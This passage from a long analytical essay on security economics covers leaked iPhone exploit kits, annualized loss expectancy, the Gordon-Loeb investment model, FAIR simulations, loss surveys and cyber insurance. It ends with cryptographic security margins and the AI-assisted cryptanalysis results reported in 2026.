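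Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a newer case, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025, Google caught a surveillance company's customer using part of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites, where it searched phones for cryptocurrency and bank details. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) reports that the security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

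Because exploits leak, a defense cannot assume that criminals will use only those they can afford to develop. Leaks do less damage to the idea of matching defenses to attackers, because the remedy in both cases was to install updates. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry. Apple had released software immune to Coruna nearly two years before Google found criminals using the kit. The clinic should therefore spend more on installing updates quickly, but it still does not need the journalist's precautions. A leaked exploit for a flaw with no patch would be more dangerous, and backups and limited access would then matter more.

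Coruna also stops running if it detects that the phone is in Lockdown Mode. That is good evidence against Mickens's fatalism, although a better-funded attacker might have a tool that runs anyway.

AI causes a similar problem for the grades, because it changes what an attacker can do on a given budget. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make poorly resourced attackers more powerful. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 break-in was easier than a real attack, but its price is well within the budget of RAND's amateurs. Defenders therefore need to recheck what each budget can buy, perhaps several times a year.

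### Who counts as a target?

Defenders may also misjudge who wants to attack them. Some see no danger, like the manager in Adams and Sasse's study, and others prepare for attackers they do not face. The Hacklore Newsletter describes a PC World article that offered everyday users advice that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, had written for people such as senior officials, journalists and dissidents.

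People can also become targets because of who they know. If the journalist is a patient at the clinic, a government might find it easier to steal the clinic's records than to hack the journalist's phone. The clinic has no reason to suspect this unless someone tells it.

These mistakes are a good reason not to leave the whole decision to individuals. Software can protect everybody by default against common attacks, and specialists can help people who may need more, as the digital-rights group Access Now does through a helpline. Its *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode* recommends the setting for people whom sophisticated attackers may target, but adds that many people who need help cannot afford Apple devices. When someone is unsure of their risk, the burden of a precaution matters most. Spending twelve hours a year to guard against a small chance of serious harm may be worthwhile, but giving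 up a smartphone probably is not.

### Software that everyone shares

The clinic and the journalist may use the same model of phone, and Apple cannot fix a flaw for the journalist without also fixing it for the clinic. A company that planned only for its average customer would leave its most threatened customers exposed. Defenses therefore cannot be matched to each user, at least in code that everyone runs.

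The company still has to weigh costs against benefits, but across all its users. A $1 million repair that reaches a billion people costs a tenth of a cent per person. That is cheap even if the flaw threatens only a few thousand of them, and the repair also protects the rest if the exploit later leaks.

The calculation changes when a protection inconveniences users. If blocking attachments took one minute a day from each of a billion people, they would lose about six billion hours a year. Lockdown Mode avoids this by making such protections optional, while everyone gets the fixes that users never notice.

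### Attackers who change their methods

Attackers can also switch to whatever defenders neglect. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $10,000 by breaking into the clinic, which costs $500 by phishing or $2,000 through an unpatched flaw. If the clinic raises the cost of phishing to $50,000, the criminal will use the flaw instead and still expect to make $8,000. To stop the attack, the clinic has to raise the cost of both routes above $10,000, and any spending that raises either cost much further is wasted.

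Dividing a security budget by how often each attack happened last year is a mistake, because those numbers partly reflect which defenses were weak. The clinic can still match its defenses to its attackers by comparing what each route would cost an attacker with what the attacker stands to gain. A criminal's potential gain limits how much protection is useful.

The journalist has no such limit, because a government may be willing to spend far more to learn the names of sources than the journalist's defenses could force it to. RAND also warns against estimating a state's costs from the price of an exploit, since a state that already owns one can reuse it for much less. The journalist has to decide how much protection to use based on the harm the sources could suffer, and may have to keep some names off every device.

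## Can cyber risk be measured well enough to set a budget?

The clinic with 20 staff could reject Lockdown Mode because the example included a 5 percent yearly chance of a $150,000 attack. A real clinic would have to find both numbers. Its own records would help little, since a business that averages one serious attack every 20 years may not have had one yet. It would need figures from other organizations, which people have been trying to collect and use since the 1970s.

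### Annualized loss expectancy

The oldest widely used method is annualized loss expectancy (ALE), the cost of one incident multiplied by the expected number of incidents a year. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, included a section on it in *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974). The bureau's *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) centered on ALE and adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM for use in federal computer centers.

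If an incident costs $200,000 and happens once in ten years, the annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is $20,000. A control (a security measure) that costs $15,000 a year and halves how often the incident happens saves $10,000 a year, so it is not worth buying.

The bureau knew that agencies would seldom have exact figures. It told them to round costs to a power of ten, from $10 to $100 million, and to use a similar scale for frequencies, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. One of its examples was a payment system in which employees could divert a check by changing the recipient's address. The bureau suggested assuming one theft every three years if one or two hundred people knew this, and one every hundred days if nearly a thousand did. With $10,000 checks, the ALE would be about $3,300 in the first case and $36,500 in the second, and neither figure comes from a record of actual thefts.

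Such rough numbers are good enough for some decisions. The bureau's imaginary agency kept rarely used files online all day, which created an estimated exposure of several million dollars. The agency could remove that exposure by connecting the files only on request, for little more than the cost of reviewing the system's requirements. The change would make sense even if the estimate were ten times too high.

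Rough estimates can't settle closer choices. The bureau also compared two controls. The first cost $10,000 a year and cut losses by $34,000, while the second cost $17,000 and cut them by $42,000, so the second saved $1,000 more after its cost. The bureau allowed agencies to refine their estimates at this stage, but an agency that knows its losses only to within a factor of ten has no reason to prefer either control.

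### The same ALE for a nuisance and a disaster

A $1 billion loss expected once in 50,000 years has an annualized loss expectancy (ALE) of $20,000, the same as a $200,000 incident expected once in 10 years. By this measure the two are equally bad, and a control that costs $15,000 a year and halves the frequency of either is not worth buying, because it would save only $10,000 a year.

Few companies could survive the larger loss. The owners of a company worth $50 million can lose only that amount, so their annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is $1,000. Customers and creditors bear the rest, which makes the loss partly an externality.

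The frequency of the $200,000 incidents is also easier to estimate than that of the $1 billion loss. A hundred similar companies would suffer about ten of the $200,000 incidents every year, so a few years of shared records would show whether the estimate was right. But if a thousand similar companies had gone 20 years without a $1 billion loss, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about once in 6,700 years. The ALE could still be as high as $150,000, in which case the $15,000 control would save $75,000 a year. It could also be so low that the control would cost more than it saved.

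### How much to spend in total

ALE helps a company judge one control at a time. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much it should spend in total to protect a set of information. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Let v be the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, so that the expected loss is v × L. If the company spends z and this lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), then

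net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. How much that comes to depends on how quickly S falls. Gordon and Loeb assumed that every dollar helps, that each helps less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. They then worked out the answer for two families of curves,

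S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β (β is at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent.

Suppose L is $400,000 and v is 0.5, so the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that, on the first curve with β = 1, spending $100,000 would halve the chance of a breach. That would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, for no net gain. The best amount to spend is $41,421, or 21 percent of the expected loss, and it would reduce that loss by $58,579.

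The 1/e comes from curves on which each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, as in the second family. If the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by x dollars, the best spending as a share of expected loss is

ln(x) ÷ x.

The best share is zero when x is 1, because not even the first dollar earns a profit. It peaks at 1/e (about 37 percent) when x is e (about 2.72), then falls, because a small amount of very productive spending removes most of the risk. When the first dollar saves $100, the best share is under 5 percent.

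Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the most worth protecting. With the second family of curves and the same L and α, spending is worthwhile only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. In their example, so many people may know about a company's plan to sell a business unit that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

They left open whether the 37 percent limit held for every curve that met their assumptions. It does not. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though these departed considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson's own begins with a curve that reaches zero at some price b,

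S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b,

and then adds a thin tail so that the risk never quite disappears. With k just above 2, this meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, and the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. If the curve may bend slightly less smoothly, k can approach 1 and the best spending approaches 100 percent.

An ordinary purchase illustrates the 100 percent case. If a $19,000 product completely removes a risk with an annualized loss expectancy (ALE) of $20,000, it is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb excluded such purchases by assuming that companies can add security a dollar at a time, with no fixed cost.

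According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov showed that the limit also holds for a large class of other curves. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the condition, log-convexity, which means that the proportion of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never increases. That paper also adds an attacker who responds to incentives, whereas Gordon and Loeb held the probability of attack fixed.

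Active Cyber (2026) reports that a forum at the University of Maryland recently honored the Gordon-Loeb model as a benchmark for planning security budgets. The model usefully corrects the idea that a company should spend as much as it stands to lose. But the 37 percent is a maximum, and it applies to spending on top of existing protection. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and acknowledged that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. Willemson points out that nobody has reason to think their curves describe any real defense.

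### Ranges instead of points

Soo Hoo, who had warned about reducing risk to a single number, wanted analysts to list every possible outcome with its likelihood instead of multiplying the two together. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) applies a similar idea. *Risk Quantification in Offensive Security* (sanch-sharma, 2025) notes that The Open Group, an industry standards body, adopted FAIR in 2013. The paper presents it as a replacement for ratings such as "high" and "medium," which nobody can add up or compare with a price.

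FAIR splits risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. Frequency depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Size includes direct costs, such as repairs, and later ones, such as lawsuits. The analyst gives a range for each of these parts instead of a single figure. A computer then simulates a year many thousands of times, each time drawing a value from every range, calculating whether an attack succeeds and recording the loss.

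Suppose a company expects a successful attack in one year out of ten, and is 90 percent sure that it would cost between $50,000 and $2 million. If the costs follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve stretched toward high values), the median attack costs about $316,000 and the average attack about $593,000. The annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is one tenth of that average, or about $59,000. The simulation would also show that nine years in ten cost nothing and that one year in a hundred costs more than $1.3 million. A manager can compare the $1.3 million with the company's cash reserves to see whether it could cover a very bad year, which the ALE alone doesn't show.

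Ranges also show whether uncertainty matters to a decision. If the frequency could be anywhere from once in 20 years to once in five, the ALE lies between $30,000 and $119,000. The $15,000 control that halves the frequency would then save between about $15,000 and $59,000. The control roughly breaks even at worst, so the company can buy it without knowing the true frequency.

Simulating more years adds no information about the world, so if the experts' ranges are wrong, the results will be wrong too. The results are also hard to check. Kovrr's *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026), by a company that builds such models, acknowledges that a client could stay below its expected loss for a decade and then exceed its one-in-a-hundred-year figure twice in 18 months. One client's experience can hardly refute the model, and Herley makes the same complaint about security advice. Someone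 with records from 10,000 clients could test it, because about 100 of them should exceed their one-in-a-hundred-year figures each year if the model is right.

### What the loss records show

In 2000, Soo Hoo applied his method to the public data then available. The reported risks justified only the cheapest additional safeguards, which suggested that companies and governments might have been right to resist spending more. He called this conclusion very weak because the data were anecdotal and many security experts thought such data understated computer crime.

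Sasha Romanosky of RAND had better data, a private collection of 12,000 incidents. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports his findings that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly a typical company's yearly budget for information security, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of yearly revenue. He compared this with fraud, which may cost businesses 5 percent of revenue (Carrier Management, 2016).

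Under the 37 percent limit, a $200,000 budget makes sense only if the company would expect to lose at least $540,000 a year without it, the cost of nearly three typical breaches. Romanosky's records leave out the attacks that existing defenses stopped, so this doesn't show that companies overspend.

His figures cover what the company pays, including investigation, customer notices, credit monitoring and legal action, but not the time and money that customers lose. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

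A typical loss is also a poor guide to the total when losses are heavy-tailed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center once reported a median loss of $575 and an average of $5,580. On a Pareto curve, the standard model of a heavy tail, that gap implies that 1 percent of the victims suffered 78 percent of the losses. In a Pareto tail, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^b. If b is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and so is the ALE. Real losses can't be infinite, but the average of the recorded losses would keep jumping with each new disaster.

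Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, reviewed studies of harm from cyber incidents and found that neither typical nor extreme losses are exceptional. They also found that stock markets react less to such incidents than they once did. These findings are somewhat reassuring for anyone setting a budget, since insurers and companies already manage other risks with heavy tails, but they do not make the tail easy to estimate.

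### Why loss surveys mislead

RAND put the cost of a breach at $200,000, while the Ponemon Institute put it at $3.5 million after surveying 314 companies in ten countries (Insurance Journal, 2016). Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a typical case. Surveys of losses also have problems, which *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley) traces to three sources.

The first is that losses have a heavy tail. If 1 percent of people suffer most of the losses, a survey of 1,000 people gets most of its information about the money lost from about ten of them. The problem is worse for cybercrime because most people have no loss to report. If 2 percent of the 1,000 are victims, the estimate depends on 20 answers, and about half of it may come from one person.

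False answers also distort surveys of losses. Men in many countries report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of each. Most of the difference comes from a small share of men who claim very large numbers. Reported losses are skewed upward in the same way, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million, each dollar claimed adds $200,000 to the national total, so one unverified claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers from its 2006 identity-theft survey of nearly 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

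The third problem is that victims are rare. If 1 percent of people are victims and 1 percent give made-up answers, up to half the reported cases could be invented, and a larger survey would not fix this. Victims may also be more willing to answer. If they respond five times as often as other people, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold.

The US Federal Trade Commission's survey estimates of identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley conclude that such surveys can't be trusted, and they advise readers to discard any that doesn't publish the median as well as the average. Their case against the published totals is strong, but it doesn't show that the true totals are small. False answers push an estimate up, but a survey with only honest answers will more often be too low than too high, because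 it will usually miss the few victims with the largest losses.

### Which defenses reduce losses?

Even a perfect estimate of losses would not tell a company how much a security control reduces them. Simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful. Suppose a bank faces ten serious attacks a year and stops nine, while a bakery faces one every five years and stops none. The bank spends far more on security and still suffers five times as many breaches. Woods and Böhme found that, in simple statistics of this kind, more spending and even installing updates are correlated with more compromise. Studies found that security did matter once they accounted for each organization's exposure and the threats it faced. But Woods and Böhme concluded that an answer to which measures effectively reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence."

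*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) is more hopeful, partly because it adds reports from insurers and security companies, who know which clients suffered losses. Across 18 studies, installing patches quickly and exposing fewer systems and services to attack were the measures most consistently linked to fewer incidents. One insurer reported that organizations running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

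The evidence on a second login factor shows how hard it is to turn such findings into a budget. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent. The insurance broker Marsh found that organizations using it were only 1.44 times less likely to make a claim, the weakest result of the 11 controls it tested. For an organization with an annual loss expectancy (ALE) of $20,000, the second factor would save $19,800 a year by Microsoft's figure and about $6,100 by Marsh's, so a $15,000 control would be worth buying only if Microsoft's figure applied. The review suggests that the results may differ because organizations install the second factor inconsistently or because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

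None of the 18 studies was a randomized trial, and companies that use one good control tend to use others. Differences in company size can also outweigh differences in security. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only 3 percent more.

### What insurers can and cannot price

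Soo Hoo expected insurers to solve the data problem, because every claim would add to their tables of losses, but this took longer than he hoped. Florêncio and Herley quote an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data." In February 2021, New York's financial regulator was still urging insurers to measure their clients' risk rigorously and to charge less to those with effective security (Isles and Rosenzweig, 2021). OODA Loop quotes Romanosky's 2016 finding of no evidence yet that insurance led companies to improve their security. The insurers' studies in the 2024 review suggest that measurement, at least, has improved.

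An insurer with many clients can cover a risk that would alarm any one of them. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $200,000 claim. The insurer expects 100 claims totaling $20 million, and if the claims are independent, it will nearly always pay between $16 million and $24 million. It can charge each client $2,000 plus expenses and a modest margin.

Now suppose the clients all use the same software, and once in a hundred years a flaw in it hits all of them in the same week. Each client's ALE is still $2,000, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $2 billion in the other. It has to have that money available every year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting $2 billion at risk, that costs $100 million a year, or $10,000 per client, five times the expected loss. *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* found that costs are higher when one incident strikes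 several organizations. It also found that companies using cloud services have lower costs, especially in small incidents, but that dependence on a few large providers probably makes rare disasters worse.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled twice that the exclusion did not apply to the attack, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez, which had sued Zurich over a $100 million claim, settled in 2022.

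Lloyd's of London responded by requiring its insurers, from March 2023, to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from dedicated cyber policies. This makes sense for an insurer that can't estimate such losses or survive them. But it leaves clients exposed to the losses for which insurance is most useful, and it invites new disputes over whether a state was behind an attack.

By 2025, the worldwide cyber insurance market exceeded $15 billion a year. Premiums rose steeply after the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021, then fell as more insurers competed and demanded basic defenses from their clients. Policies usually last a year, and insurers price them largely on past claims, so the price of a policy sold in early 2026 could not reflect the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials have reported since September. If that rise produces many claims, the 2026 premiums will have been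 too low.

### When rough numbers are enough

A buyer who can't estimate how often an incident will happen can work backward, as Mueller and Stewart did for homeland security, and calculate how often it must happen for the control to pay for itself. The $15,000 control that halves the frequency of a $200,000 incident pays for itself if the incident would otherwise happen more than once in about seven years. A company that has had one such incident in 30 years, and whose competitors report much the same, can reject the control without a more precise estimate.

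For the $1 billion loss, the same control pays for itself if the loss would otherwise happen more than once in about 33,000 years. Nobody could use historical records to tell that rate from once in 50,000 years, so the company can't rely on ALE to decide, especially if the damage would be irreparable. It has to ask instead whether it could survive the loss and what it would give up to avoid ruin.

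Comparing controls takes less information than setting a total budget. If two controls address the same incident, the incident's cost and frequency affect both equally, so a company needs to know only each control's price and the share of incidents it prevents. Evidence that prompt patching works is therefore useful even to a company that doesn't know its ALE. Insurance quotes can help set the total. If an insurer with claims data and money at stake offers to cover the clinic's $150,000 attack for $5,000 a year, it probably thinks the expected loss is below the clinic's estimate of $7,500.

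The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that policymakers cannot say how secure their countries' systems are or which policies reduce harm most. It proposes measuring the harm itself, because otherwise a government can't tell whether its security spending is making anyone safer.

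## Why does cryptography keep near-absolute standards?

A company that doesn't know how often a $1 billion loss will happen cannot reliably decide what to spend on preventing it. Cryptographers don't know how likely somebody is to find a flaw in their ciphers either, so they make known attacks require far more computation than anyone could perform. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. Its smallest version, AES-128, has 2^128 possible keys. A billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

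Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a working system (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). This strict standard is close to the absolutist stance, yet many critics of absolutism accept it for ciphers.

### Security margins

A security margin is the gap between a cipher's full strength and the best known attack on it. AES repeats the same scrambling steps in rounds, 10 for AES-128 and 14 for AES-256, the version with the longest key. Researchers measure the margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

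The best attacks on AES-128 reach 7 of its 10 rounds, apart from methods that barely beat trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to make the 7-round attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks of text with the same key. A billion computers each encrypting a billion bytes a second would take about 20 million years to do that.

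### Why the extra strength is worth having

Extra cryptographic strength is usually cheap. AES-256 does 40 percent more rounds than AES-128, and its longer key multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^128. If a company spends $1 million a year on computing and 1 percent of that goes to AES-128, switching to AES-256 would add about $4,000 a year. Users don't have to do anything, so Herley's complaint that security advice wastes people's time does not apply.

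Some cryptographic designs lose much of their appeal if they are given a wide security margin. Anthropic's researchers found an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Doubling its keys would restore the lost strength but remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

Another reason is that one design protects billions of people. P-256 is a popular standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, a type of public-key cryptography. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses a P-256 key, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). A stolen password opens one person's account, but somebody who worked out an authority's private key could forge certificates even for websites that had never dealt with that authority.

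An attacker who has found a break can also repeat it at little cost, which brings the attack close to the zero-cost limit, where the binary model applies to everyone. But if the break needs a great deal of computing for each key, the attacker still has to choose which keys are worth attacking.

A cryptographic break may also go unnoticed. Theft from a bank account shows up on the statement, but decrypting a copied message leaves no trace. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has known of a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves for over a decade. His main evidence is that in 2015 the agency dropped one such curve, P-256, from its approved list while still accepting RSA, an older public-key method, at the same nominal strength. This evidence is circumstantial, and the NSA attributed the change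 at the time to progress in quantum computing. But counting breaches could not settle the question, because victims would not know they had been breached.

Finally, attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when they find a way. Most security failures stop doing new harm once repaired, but Hurst points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that whoever recorded the old traffic still has a copy. How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't mind who reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

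### What a security proof establishes

Many public-key methods come with a proof by reduction, which shows how to turn any efficient attack on the method into an efficient way of solving a well-known mathematical problem. If the problem cannot be solved efficiently, no efficient attack can exist.

The method that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has an unusually simple proof. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Suppose that somebody builds a machine that can undo this by finding square roots. Anyone could then use the machine to factor N:

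1. Choose a random number r, square it, and give the machine the remainder after dividing by N.
2. The machine returns a number s with the same squared remainder. There are usually four such numbers, and the machine cannot know which one was r.
3. Half the time, s is neither r nor N − r. The largest number that divides both N and the difference between r and s is then one of the secret primes.

For example, let N be 77 and r be 10. The square of r is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by N. If the machine returns 32, the difference between 32 and r is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11. So 77 is 11 × 7. Reading Rabin's messages is therefore at least as hard as factoring.

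However, the difficulty of factoring is only a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that a problem takes too long to solve. Bellovin notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, and that RSA's security only "probably" rests on its difficulty. Newer assumptions have had much less testing. SIKE, a candidate in the US competition for new encryption standards, looked strong until researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. The attack's running time grew so slowly with key size that longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

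Failed attacks can never prove a hardness assumption, which in this respect resembles the security claims Herley calls unfalsifiable. But one successful algorithm can refute it, and cryptographers publish their designs and reward people who break them. They therefore have better evidence than most security advice does, though it doesn't guarantee security.

### Getting around the cipher

Criminals seldom attack the mathematics of encryption. For his 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that most of it came from errors in implementation and management. One bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a thief could write somebody else's account number on his own card and use his own PIN to empty the other account. Another bank's branch manual contained a 14-digit test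 code that made one type of cash machine pay out ten banknotes.

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, said in his Turing Award lecture that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of penetrating it. If a criminal can get a clinic's records for $500 by phishing, making the clinic's cipher even harder to break does not make the records safer.

That is a good reason to spend the next dollar or hour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that ciphers should be weaker. The other routes are easiest for attackers partly because ciphers are so strong, just as email phishing may cause few breaches because filters stop it. When a large security margin takes few extra resources, a defender can stop thinking about the cipher and work on securing the cash machine.

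Strengthening cryptography in a hurry can do harm, though. After Anthropic published an attack on newer ciphers in November 2026, Ryan (2026) advised organizations already using those ciphers to do nothing yet, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. He thought they were more likely to expose their data by making a mistake while changing keys than by waiting.

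### Too Much Crypto

Some cryptographers think the security margins are excessive even by cryptography's own standards. In his 2019 paper *Too Much Crypto*, Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued that designers had chosen the number of rounds before anyone understood the ciphers well, and that two decades of attacks had since made little progress. He wanted to cut the number of rounds so that each design would have a similar margin.

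| Algorithm | Current rounds | Aumasson's proposal | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 times |
| ChaCha20 (a cipher) | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| SHA-3 (a hash function) | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times |

The proposal applies the critics' reasoning to cryptography. If no plausible attacker can break 8 rounds, the other 12 use computing time and electricity without protecting anyone.

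The usual reply is that past progress is a poor guide to future attacks, and that a standard may stay in use for decades after someone finds a better attack. Removing rounds saves a little computation each day, but if a cipher turns out to have too few, replacing it takes years and cannot protect traffic that attackers have already recorded.

Attacks found with AI have since provided some evidence for each side. The new attack on AES is faster but still reaches only 7 rounds, so Aumasson's 9-round version would remain safe from it. But Anthropic's researchers also attacked LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new attack needed fewer than 2^30 messages and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. A 14-round LEA might have seemed safe a year earlier but would now look reckless. Aumasson's case is strongest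 for ciphers that experts have studied as heavily as AES.

### What AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI models also produced attacks on public-key cryptography and refuted several well-known conjectures about how hard certain problems are to solve. Most of these results do not threaten any cipher in use.

| Result | What it affects | Danger to systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attack on 7-round AES | A deliberately weakened AES | None |
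| Attack on HAWK | A proposed signature method | None, since nobody has deployed it |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Complexity theory, and the theory of some newer ciphers | None known |
| Refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses | Complexity theory | None |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | The mathematics behind two new US standards | None at current sizes |
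| Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA | Keys of an outdated size | Old systems that still use them |
| Undisclosed weaknesses | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Real, but not immediate |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, grows exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI refuted it in October. Anyone can turn the search for an AES key into a 3-SAT problem, but doing so for a 128-bit key takes thousands of values, so an algorithm that is faster only on enormous problems can be much slower than trying every key.

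The 3SUM hypothesis was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifying a proof from an Anthropic model, reduced the exponent to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even ignoring the new method's overhead. They also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points from 3 to 2.9995. No cipher in common use depends on either problem.

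The lattice attack came closer to real systems. ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, are American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and both use lattices with extra algebraic structure for speed. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. The algorithm gains its advantage as the structured pieces get larger, but the standards keep each piece the same size and add strength by using more pieces.

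The result still has some bearing on the future. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run." CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though these are only slightly faster than exponential time.

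Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA, announced in November, does concern real keys. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, found a way around older protections on digital signatures and a weakness related to factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. NIST stopped approving keys of that size for new signatures after 2013, so organizations that followed its advice had moved to longer keys well before the discovery.

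### The undisclosed weakness

On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to replace their public-key cryptography faster because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. They did not publish their methods or name the algorithms.

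The most likely candidates are 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521 but still allowed 3072-bit RSA keys. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys.

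Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072 and would probably look the same without a new attack. Martin (2026) points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google may also have been following that guidance. Valsorda's reading fits the evidence best, but it is still an inference.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, only a rich attacker could use the method at first, and most people would be safe until it got cheaper.

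### Replacing the ciphers

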